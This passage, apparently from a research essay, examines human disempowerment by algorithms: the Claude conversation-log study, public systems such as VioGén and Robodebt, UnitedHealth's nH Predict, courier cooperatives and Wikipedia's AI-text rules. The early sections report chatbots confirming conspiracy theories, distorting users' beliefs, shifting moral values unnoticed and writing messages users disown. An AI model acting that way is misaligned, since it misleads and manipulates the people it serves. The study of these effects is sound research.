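### Beliefs and judgement in 1.5 million conversations

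Chatbot users often have no formal recommendation to override or decision to appeal, so an investigator has to ask whether they still think for themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or deliberation. It notes that most studies ask people about their intentions or their use of AI rather than observing their reliance on it.

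Conversation logs come closer to measuring human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

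Situational disempowerment is a narrower concept than loss of human influence. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation. A ride-hailing driver who understands how little say she has over her pay, and still acts on her own values, is not situationally disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. A system could therefore score well on this measure and badly on every other measure in the list.

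Because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what people value, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential over a patient because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, even if she never misuses it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

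Severe cases were rare. The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's summary of the study, the second from the paper:

| Type | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Neither column is a subset of the other, because the search for actual disempowerment also covered conversations with moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases of each type were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

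The signs of actual disempowerment included a user saying that she had sent a message Claude wrote and that "it wasn't me". Other users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most never expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues treat the rates of actual disempowerment as a lower bound, since someone who regrets taking advice may not come back to say so.

The blank result for value judgements deserves particular caution, because people who don't know that their values have shifted won't express regret in a chat log. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and other scenarios with a control chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not notice the persuasive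 intent and rated both chatbots equally convincing. The researchers could detect the change only because they had asked for people's judgements before and after the chat.

### A rise with no settled cause

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

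The increase built up over several months, while a new model would more naturally cause a sudden jump, so the timing doesn't clearly favour the design explanation, even though Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. People were bringing up more personal subjects, but that can't fully explain the increase because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had less reason to send ratings about anything else, leaving worrying conversations as a larger share of the sample. Anthropic adds that flattery by its models has been declining from one generation to the next. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

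Flagged conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

This fits the approval loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues also tested part of the loop's training step. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and a standard Anthropic preference model picked the one it scored highest.

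If the preference model rewarded disempowerment, letting it pick from more answers should have produced more of it. The rate hardly changed, so the model neither passed on the users' apparent taste for these answers nor corrected for it. The program that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The test also provides little evidence about what happens when a company trains directly on thumbs up, which is a choice for the company's managers.

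### Why one company's logs can't separate owner from design

All 1.5 million conversations were with one company's product. The logs could look the same whether every flagged conversation resulted from Anthropic's commercial interests or was an accidental result of training, and more conversations from the same company wouldn't help distinguish these causes. Anthropic could learn something about design by randomly assigning users to two versions of Claude, but that wouldn't show what would have happened under a different owner.

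Logs from a second company would add a different owner, but also a different model and different users. The difference in users alone can create a large gap. Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with rates of 8% for relationships and 0.5% for software. If relationships make up 5% of one chatbot's conversations and 30% of the other's, and the rest are about software, their overall rates are about 0.9% and 2.8%. A fair comparison would have to match topics, and ideally the users as well.

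Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat the analysis. As of October 2026, no other developer appears to have published a replication using its own logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) also uses real conversations, but on the narrower subject of delusions.

Testing models with simulated users avoids the problem that different models have different customers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations and used another model to judge the results. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests that looked for something good, but avoided the harm in only 53.1% of the tests that looked for something bad. In the conversations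 that human experts reviewed, a majority of the experts agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time. This method allows models to be compared on equal terms, but it does not replicate the Claude study, because a simulated user has no beliefs to distort.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers nearly always test a model through its programming interface, while the public uses an app such as ChatGPT. The audit compares the two because the app is also part of the design.

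Comparing many companies' models cannot separate the effects of ownership from those of design, even when the test is perfectly matched. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) measured how sixty language models respond when a user pushes back. For the most vendor-dependent responses, such as holding firm while showing empathy or giving in with a warning, the vendor accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between models. Those two responses were less closely related to capability, with correlations of 0.30 and −0.55. The 60% combines any effects of ownership, training methods and engineers, because a vendor's models usually share all three.

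## Comparing publicly run systems with privately run ones

An investigator needs a second operator with different interests to learn what a different owner would have done. A public body is the usual choice because it has no shareholders. If people have as little influence over its system as over a private firm's, private profit can't fully explain their lack of influence.

### Setting up a fair comparison

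The investigator first looks for two systems that do the same job. A score police use to decide how closely to protect a woman and a score an insurer uses to decide when to stop paying for a nursing home may rely on similar statistics, but their errors harm different people in different ways.

Stakes and workload also need to match. A police officer who lowers a risk score and turns out to be wrong may have to answer for a death, while one who leaves it alone can blame the software. A care coordinator who lets a patient stay another week costs her employer money. Both have reasons to defer to the software, but a difference in how often they do so could reflect the difference between fear of blame and pressure to save money, rather than who runs the system.

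The comparison then needs the same measure for public and private systems, ideally the share of known errors that staff correct. Operators usually publish only an override rate, if anything.

Finally, the investigator checks who built each system and who controls it. Public ownership means that a public body holds the rights to a system or runs it. Public control means that people outside the agency, such as claimants, judges or elected representatives, can find out how the system works and get it changed. A system can have the first without the second, so the investigator should ask:

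- Who chose what the system predicts, and who can change its thresholds?
- Can the operator alter the software, or only the vendor?
- Who saves money when the system refuses someone?
- Who outside the organisation can force it to disclose or change anything?

The line between publicly and privately run systems can blur. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, announced a six-state pilot starting in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them much the same interest in refusing treatment as a private insurer has, even though Medicare is public.

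### How often public officials overrule the software

Polish job centres began profiling the unemployed in 2014. Staff gave each person the computer-based interview described in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, and the software assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were assigned the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned the third, which reduced their chances of assistance.

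Staff could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon. The report drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people.

Trust in the software doesn't explain this figure very well. AlgorithmWatch notes that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The rules made it difficult to move someone to another profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Polish clerks therefore seem to have followed the tool, which many of them disliked, because the ministry had left them little room to do otherwise.

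The system ended because of a different defect. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner objected that the government had decided which data the tool would use, when parliament should have set this out in law. The Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government scrapped profiling in 2019.

VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry oversees, scores the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Police can overrule the score and are trained in when to do so. Officials said police accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, also found that only 35% of women knew their score, although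 it determines their protection.

The 5% override rate among Spanish police is almost nine times the Polish rate, but the gap may reflect more errors to correct rather than more independent officers. About 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported being harmed again. A judicial review covered 98 women killed by partners or former partners, and The Star reports that 55 of them had received one of those two ratings. Because the review covered only killings, it can't show how often a low rating is wrong. A later attack also doesn't prove that the officer could have foreseen it.

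Outsiders have had trouble learning more about VioGén. Eticas (2024) reports that it offered those in charge of the system a free, confidential internal audit at several meetings. They welcomed the idea but did not act on it, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. A democratic state owns VioGén, but the public has little control over it.

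Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009 to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. Professionals make the final decision, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from it in 3.2% of cases.

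Some of this agreement may be deserved. Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. The Catalan Justice Department told Ara that an external audit in 2023 had found a "robust predictive capacity" (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*). However, Eticas cites an official study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in which 42.7% of those rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence did not reoffend. If Castillo is right about leniency, an official who defers to RisCanvi may give up her own influence and release a prisoner she would otherwise have kept in prison.

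Experiments can separate agreement from deference better than agency records can. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and lay people to use a machine-learning version of RisCanvi to predict whether released prisoners would be imprisoned again. Because each prisoner's outcome is known, researchers can tell whether people who followed the algorithm were right to do so.

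Other Spanish prisons use a much older tool, a ten-factor risk table that the Justice Ministry commissioned from a psychologist in 1993. More than 200 court rulings cited it in 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025). The table rates foreign prisoners without local ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factor. Officials can therefore keep using a questionable score for three decades without modern AI or a profit-seeking owner.

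### A private case: nH Predict

The private comparison comes from Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide Medicare benefits. An insurer that spends less on care keeps more of that money. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million patients. UnitedHealth Group has owned naviHealth, the company behind the tool, since 2020.

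Journalists at the health news site STAT found that UnitedHealth had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, according to Healthcare Finance News. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to internal documents. Patients and their families repeated the claim in the *Complaint* (2023) that began Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. A separate *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, alleges the same target there and says employees who deviated from the projections faced discipline or dismissal.

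For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, it would leave staff almost no discretion. If it applied to a coordinator's average, she could keep one patient longer if she discharged another sooner. The override rate would be very different in these two cases, and UnitedHealth doesn't appear to have published its rate.

UnitedHealth Group disputes the premise in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't deny it, and that only physicians can deny it, applying Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though they make the final choice of date. The software can therefore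 influence when a patient's coverage comes up for review even if every physician judges independently, and an override rate for denials would not measure that influence.

| System | Who runs it | Published sign of deference | Outside pressure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Labour ministry and job centres | Staff changed 0.58% of profiles | Constitutional ruling, then abolition |
| VioGén | Spanish Interior Ministry | Police accept about 95% of scores | Eticas audited it from outside |
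| RisCanvi | Catalan Justice Department | Staff reportedly depart from 3.2% of results | Academic criticism and outside audits |
| nH Predict | naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth | Alleged target of staying within 1% of projected days | Lawsuits and a Senate inquiry |

The first three rows suggest that public staff rarely overrule their software. They don't show whether private staff do so even less, because an override rate records what staff did and can't be compared directly with a target they were told to meet.

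### Was it the algorithm or the insurer?

The best evidence on motive comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. The insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The report doesn't settle whether technology or human discretion caused the denials.

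Evidence from two rival insurers favours the ownership explanation. CVS tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be denied. CVS also shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Both designs were workable and would have approved more care or demanded less paperwork, but CVS rejected them because of the cost. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after staff training on how to assess such requests. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used automation to deny care, so software may have had little to do with the increase.

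A later federal review, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, insurers' own teams 11% and other contractors 9%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. That gap may reflect naviHealth's methods, or the insurers that hire it and the cases they send. Denial rates across the 19 companies in the review ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), so being a private insurer doesn't by itself determine how often a company denies requests.

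The companies denied 12% of requests overall. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals. For every 1,000 requests, that means 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Nearly 100 denials stood, almost all of them because nobody appealed. The high success rate casts doubt on the original denials, but it doesn't show the error rate among denials that nobody appealed.

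As of October 2026, no court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims concern UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies every allegation it doesn't expressly admit.

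The plaintiffs are now entitled to evidence that bears directly on the two explanations. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's development goals and on whether its developers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also produce its projected savings from buying naviHealth, records of staff incentives, and its internal AI review board's papers on the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. If the documents showed the same staff targets before and after the purchase, that would be evidence against UnitedHealth's ownership having introduced the targets.

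The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking to proceed as a class action and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court extended an expert deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

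### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the search for overpaid welfare. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no income.

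Staff previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. From 2016 the system wrote to recipients and left them to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't, it could raise a debt against them.

She could appeal, and tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it, so individuals could win their own cases while it went on using the method on everyone else.

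The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that government lawyers had warned about the method in 2014. In February 2025, Australia's anti-corruption commission began investigating six people the royal commission had referred to it. That September, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

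### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for review, with Dutch citizenship as one of the factors. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring files received no explanation of the score.

The model caused less of the damage than many retellings imply. Under the administration's reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. Human investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, including about 300 families who used one childcare agency. Parents could object, but officials withheld documents and took years to respond. The country's highest administrative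 court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

A parliamentary inquiry called its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. A second inquiry in 2024 blamed parliament, the government and the courts. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensation was still under way.

In both affairs people eventually regained some influence through courts, journalists and parliament. That took years, and most of those affected had already paid.

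### Is a ministry also an owner with something to gain?

These public cases are strong evidence against the narrow claim that people lose influence because private owners want profit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a publicly run system had a 10% chance of an override rate as low as Poland's if that claim were true, and a 60% chance if the design explanation were true. The likelihood ratio would then be 6 in favour of design.

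A defender of the ownership explanation can reply that ministries have interests too. Officials promoted Robodebt as a way to save more than a billion dollars, and Dutch ministers were under pressure to look tough after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013. The defender could then make the broader claim that any owner who gains from refusals will weaken people's means of contesting them. If the Polish result had a 50% chance under that claim, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the public cases hardly distinguish the two explanations.

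The reply is reasonable for Robodebt, because the aim of saving money came first and the design served it. It is less convincing for VioGén. A low score saves some police time, but the Interior Ministry gains nothing obvious when an officer accepts that score and the woman is attacked again. Fear of personal blame explains the officers' behaviour at least as well as the ministry's interests do.

Public officials chose income averaging in Australia and the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands, so defenders can't support the narrow claim in either scandal by pointing to vendors. They may be right about some systems, where a public agency bought a product from a company with commercial aims and can no longer change it.

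Robodebt and the Dutch affair are famous because they went badly wrong, and nobody has a comparable list of public systems whose users kept their influence. Public bodies also face inquiries that can compel evidence, while much of what is known about nH Predict comes from leaks and litigation. An investigator who counted scandals might therefore conclude that public systems are worse when their failures are just easier to discover.

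### Same tool, different accountability

Better evidence would come from organisations that use the same software but answer to different people. If design is the cause, their staff should correct about the same share of errors. If owners' interests are the cause, staff should correct a larger share where refusing claims doesn't save the operator money, or where claimants can remove the people in charge.

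Poland nearly provided this test, since many local job centres used one national tool, but there was little variation to study. The offices changed only about 0.6% of profiles overall. Even if half of them had never changed a profile, and all had similar caseloads, the other half would have changed only about 1.2%, so local management can't have had much effect on the overall rate. The offices also followed the same ministry rules, so the ministry's influence can't be separated from the software's.

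Spain's police forces offer a looser comparison. The Basque force uses its own 20-question score for domestic violence and includes the result in every report to a judge. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* says this does not happen in other similar systems. If review by a judge makes a difference, judges should correct errors that police elsewhere let stand, but they may instead defer to the score. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice, but it relies on legal and institutional documents and doesn't measure how officials behave.

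The most promising comparison may be within Medicare Advantage. naviHealth works for several insurers, and the inspector general has already collected denials and appeals from 19 parent companies. A researcher could compare non-profit and shareholder-owned insurers that use naviHealth for similar patients. If the non-profits denied just as much care, the contractor or its software would be the more likely cause, unless the non-profits were under the same pressure to cut costs. If they denied much less, ownership would matter even when both groups used nH Predict, and the researcher could then look for the targets each insurer had set for naviHealth's staff.

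## Comparing worker-owned and user-governed systems with investor-owned ones

A publicly run system has no shareholders, but the people it makes decisions about don't run it either. An unemployed person in Poland had no more control over the profiling tool than a patient has over nH Predict. In a drivers' cooperative, the drivers elect the board and can tell it to change the software.

Cooperatives are a better test of the ownership explanation than state systems, because a ministry may gain from refusing claims, while drivers who own their app gain nothing by hiding its pay formula from themselves. If those drivers still can't see or change how the app pays them, the cause is probably the software, the market or how the cooperative is run.

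### Making the comparison fair

The investigator starts with a cooperative and an investor-owned firm that do the same work in the same city. As with public systems, she also checks who can change the software. Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* that small local delivery platforms in the United States often rent their software, mainly from two vendors, and that it can be expensive and hard to adapt. Couriers could therefore own such a platform and still be unable to change how it assigns orders. But if the investigator found a cooperative and an investor-owned firm renting the same software, she could compare the two kinds of ownership with the design almost fixed.

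People who join cooperatives differ from other workers, which can distort the comparison. Suppose committed couriers score 10 points higher for influence than other couriers wherever they work, and that they make up 90% of a cooperative but 20% of an investor-owned firm. The cooperative's average would be 7 points higher even if ownership had no effect. Following the same couriers as they move between the two would reduce the problem. Better still, a cooperative with too many applicants could admit some by lottery, and a researcher could compare them with those who were not admitted.

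Size also distorts the comparison. Fifteen people can settle a rota by talking to each other, whoever owns the business, so a small cooperative should be compared with a small private firm.

Investigators also tend to see only the cooperatives that survive. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) surveyed platform cooperatives, which are member-owned businesses that operate through an app or website, and counted more than 60 that had become inactive or closed. In the invented ride-hailing figures used earlier, drivers averaged 37 points in a cooperative and 21.5 under investors. If 60 of every 100 cooperatives closed and their drivers went back to the investors' app, everyone who had joined a cooperative would average 0.4 × 37 + 0.6 × 21.5, or 27.7 points. That is a gain of 6.2 points, but someone who visited only the survivors would report a gain of 15.5. Investor-backed start-ups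 often close too, so a fair study would follow both kinds of business from the year they opened.

### Bike couriers in Germany

Schreyer's *Chained to the App* compares a multinational food-delivery company with a collective of bike couriers. The company had roughly 7,000 to 10,000 couriers in Germany, while the collective had 15 members in January 2021. Six former Deliveroo workers founded the collective to avoid management by algorithm.

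Schreyer held 12 interviews with 18 of the company's riders between 2017 and 2023, and analysed documents and a closed chat group. She had much less material on the collective. The pandemic prevented her from observing its work, so she relied on documents, a four-hour conversation with two members and five telephone interviews.

| | Company | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | An algorithm drafts the staffing plan, planners adjust it, and the app directs the work | Members take turns as dispatcher, and riders can agree changes with them |
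| Tracking | The app tracks each rider's status and order history | The software offers live tracking, but members leave it off |
| Discretion | Riders have little room to depart from the set steps | Riders can decline orders |
| Incentives | Bonus thresholds, nudges and game-like features | No rankings or performance totals, though some riders choose to use the fitness app Strava |

The most useful finding here is that the collective rejected live tracking. Its software, which comes from a federation of courier cooperatives called CoopCycle, includes the feature, but members decided against it because customers who watch a rider on a map expect her to keep moving and can't tell when she has a flat tyre. Courier software therefore doesn't make surveillance unavoidable, which fits the view that owners choose the design. The decision doesn't show what investors would do with the program, because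 CoopCycle shares it only with democratically run collectives.

Other differences are harder to attribute to ownership. The company employed its couriers, while the collective's members were self-employed, and self-employed people can usually turn down jobs. The collective also admitted people who shared its aims, which is a clear example of the selection problem.

Even within the collective, ownership and influence didn't match exactly. Only three of the 15 members were shareholders in the legal partnership, but all of them could vote at meetings every two weeks. Members couldn't edit CoopCycle's code, but they could request changes, and its developers often fixed problems within minutes. One member told Schreyer that newcomers sometimes felt unable to share their opinions.

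The company's workers gained some influence without an ownership stake. German employees can elect works councils to represent them. Workday is a personnel program that analyses staff feedback. The company's general works council stopped the company from introducing it for riders and negotiated how the company could use it on office staff. A study that ignored works councils might credit investors with restraint that employees had forced on them.

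*From Commodification to Cooperation*, a larger comparison by Verhuyck, examines four traditional and six cooperative platforms for the transparency of their terms, their working conditions and the quality of their earnings. She describes her preliminary findings as mixed and reports that the cooperatives were often less transparent, possibly because they face weaker legal duties or have less professional administration. But members may know more than the written terms show. Although the German collective relied on a verbal agreement, every member could see its finances and how many hours the others had worked.

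### How The Drivers Cooperative lost its app

The Drivers Cooperative is a driver-owned ride-hailing business in New York City. Tortorici studied it through 16 interviews and more than six months of observation, including three months in the city in 2024. The cooperative launched publicly in May 2021, and by 2022 it had recruited over 9,000 drivers and earned $6.1 million in a year. Members elected the board, and a separate panel reviewed the cooperative's decisions to cut off drivers' access to the app.

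The cost of the app turned members against each other. The cooperative spent $600,000 on it in 2022 alone, mostly from grants. Engineers in New York charge $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earn roughly $20 to $40, and many drivers resented seeing so much of their capital go into software. The app also couldn't handle shared rides, and it gave drivers no way to prove they had finished a job, so the brokers who subcontracted trips to them could withhold payment. In December 2023 a driver warned colleagues that engineering and maintenance were costing nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers.

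Erik Forman, a co-founder who had led the app's development, resigned from the board in October 2023. The cooperative stopped paying for a Google service that the app needed, while Forman and the engineers kept improving the app through a new company. Drivers in Minneapolis and Colorado began using it the following year. For several months there was, in Tortorici's words, "a cooperative without an app, and an app without a cooperative". He describes the split as a separation of the drivers from the engineers under pressure.

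By the summer of 2024, fewer than 50 drivers worked full-time for the New York cooperative. They carried passengers under a subcontract from the city's transport service for disabled people, and a third-party system sent them their trips. They still owned the cooperative, but they had lost their influence over the software because they could no longer afford to pay the engineers, who had the code and the skill to maintain it.

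Competition explains part of this. To win passengers from Uber and Lyft, the cooperative needed an app that could match riders and drivers in real time, which cost more than it could raise. It responded by giving up on those passengers, not by copying its rivals' controls over drivers. Members also blamed poorly drafted bylaws, power struggles and a lack of openness, and Tortorici says a single case can't show whether internal or external causes mattered most.

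Members elected a new board in September 2024, and a year later the cooperative had reconnected with its app, ending the split. Some drivers also told Tortorici that their earnings had improved or that the developers had listened to them.

### Wikipedia's editors and AI text

Wikipedia has no investors either, but its governance differs from a cooperative's. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the site and employs the engineers. The volunteer editors of each language edition write its articles and decide what may go in them.

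In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial that would have let 10% of mobile visitors opt in to AI-generated summaries of some articles. Editors objected to the idea and to the lack of consultation, and one pointed out that the "discussion" the Foundation cited had only one participant, a Foundation employee. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*, the Foundation cancelled the trial before it began. It said it had no plans to introduce summaries without involving editors.

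Wikipedia's editors then restricted AI-generated text themselves. A guideline adopted in November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, covered only new articles generated from scratch. In March 2026, editors of the English edition extended it to existing articles by a vote of 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. Editors may still use AI to translate and to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided a person checks the result. David Lovett, a veteran editor quoted in Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), thinks the rule is too weak.

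German-language editors had gone further in February, voting 208 to 108 to prohibit text that a language model had created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the Foundation, which runs the site, favours a less restrictive approach, so the editors overrode its preference.

The Foundation has since built a tool that helps enforce such rules. Diff's *Tech News 2026* (2026) explains that the tool warns people who paste text that probably came from one of five chatbots, and that each community can change the warning's wording and the policy it links to.

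It is less clear how well the rules work. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* cites estimates from Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March rule. A detection company flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu says the fall could be due to the rules or to models whose text is harder to detect, and some of it may have come before the March vote.

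These episodes show that editors have considerable power over Wikipedia's rules, but they have less over the Foundation's direction. In May 2026 the Foundation disbanded a team of five engineers and a manager who built tools for editors, while its staff were trying to form a union. More than 800 editors pledged to strike if the union asked them to.

Wikipedia's readers have less say than its editors and may want something different. In an earlier experiment, 75% of respondents found the AI-generated summaries useful, though only 8% of visitors had clicked on one, according to ActuIA's *The experimentation of AI-generated Wikipedia article summaries comes to an abrupt halt*. An investigator who calls Wikipedia "user-governed" should say whether she means readers or editors.

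Wikipedia's editors may have power more because the Wikimedia Foundation needs their unpaid work than because it has no investors. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also relies on volunteers but belongs to an investment company, Prosus. In 2023 its managers restricted moderators from removing answers they suspected AI had written. Many moderators went on strike for about two months and won back some of their discretion. Volunteers at both sites made managers retreat, although those at Stack Overflow had to stop work to do it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect volunteers to lose some of this leverage under either kind of owner if AI systems could write and check an encyclopedia without them.

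### Do cooperatives come to resemble their rivals?

The idea that markets undermine cooperatives is much older than apps. In 1891 Beatrice Potter, later Beatrice Webb, argued that workers' cooperatives in Britain tended either to fail or to turn into ordinary businesses. Rosa Luxemburg argued in *Social Reform or Revolution* that competition forced worker-owners either to drive themselves as hard as any employer would, which made their firm effectively a capitalist business, or to close it.

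Later researchers disputed that this decline, which they call degeneration, is inevitable. Chris Cornforth, who studied British worker cooperatives, argued in 1995 that members can revive democratic control. Gabriel Burdín found in 2014 that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were less likely to close than conventional ones. Ben Craig and John Pencavel found in 1992 that plywood cooperatives in the American Northwest tended to cut pay when prices fell, while conventional mills cut jobs. Cooperatives can therefore respond differently from conventional firms to the same market pressure.

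To test for convergence, an investigator records a cooperative's controls when it opens and again each year. She might note whether it tracks workers live, penalises them for refusing jobs, ranks them or hides the pay formula. She also records its size, its members' pay and its rivals' prices, because cooperatives often grow and meet stronger rivals at the same time. What she concludes depends on where the controls appear:

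| Where cooperatives adopt their rivals' controls | What this favours |
|---|---|
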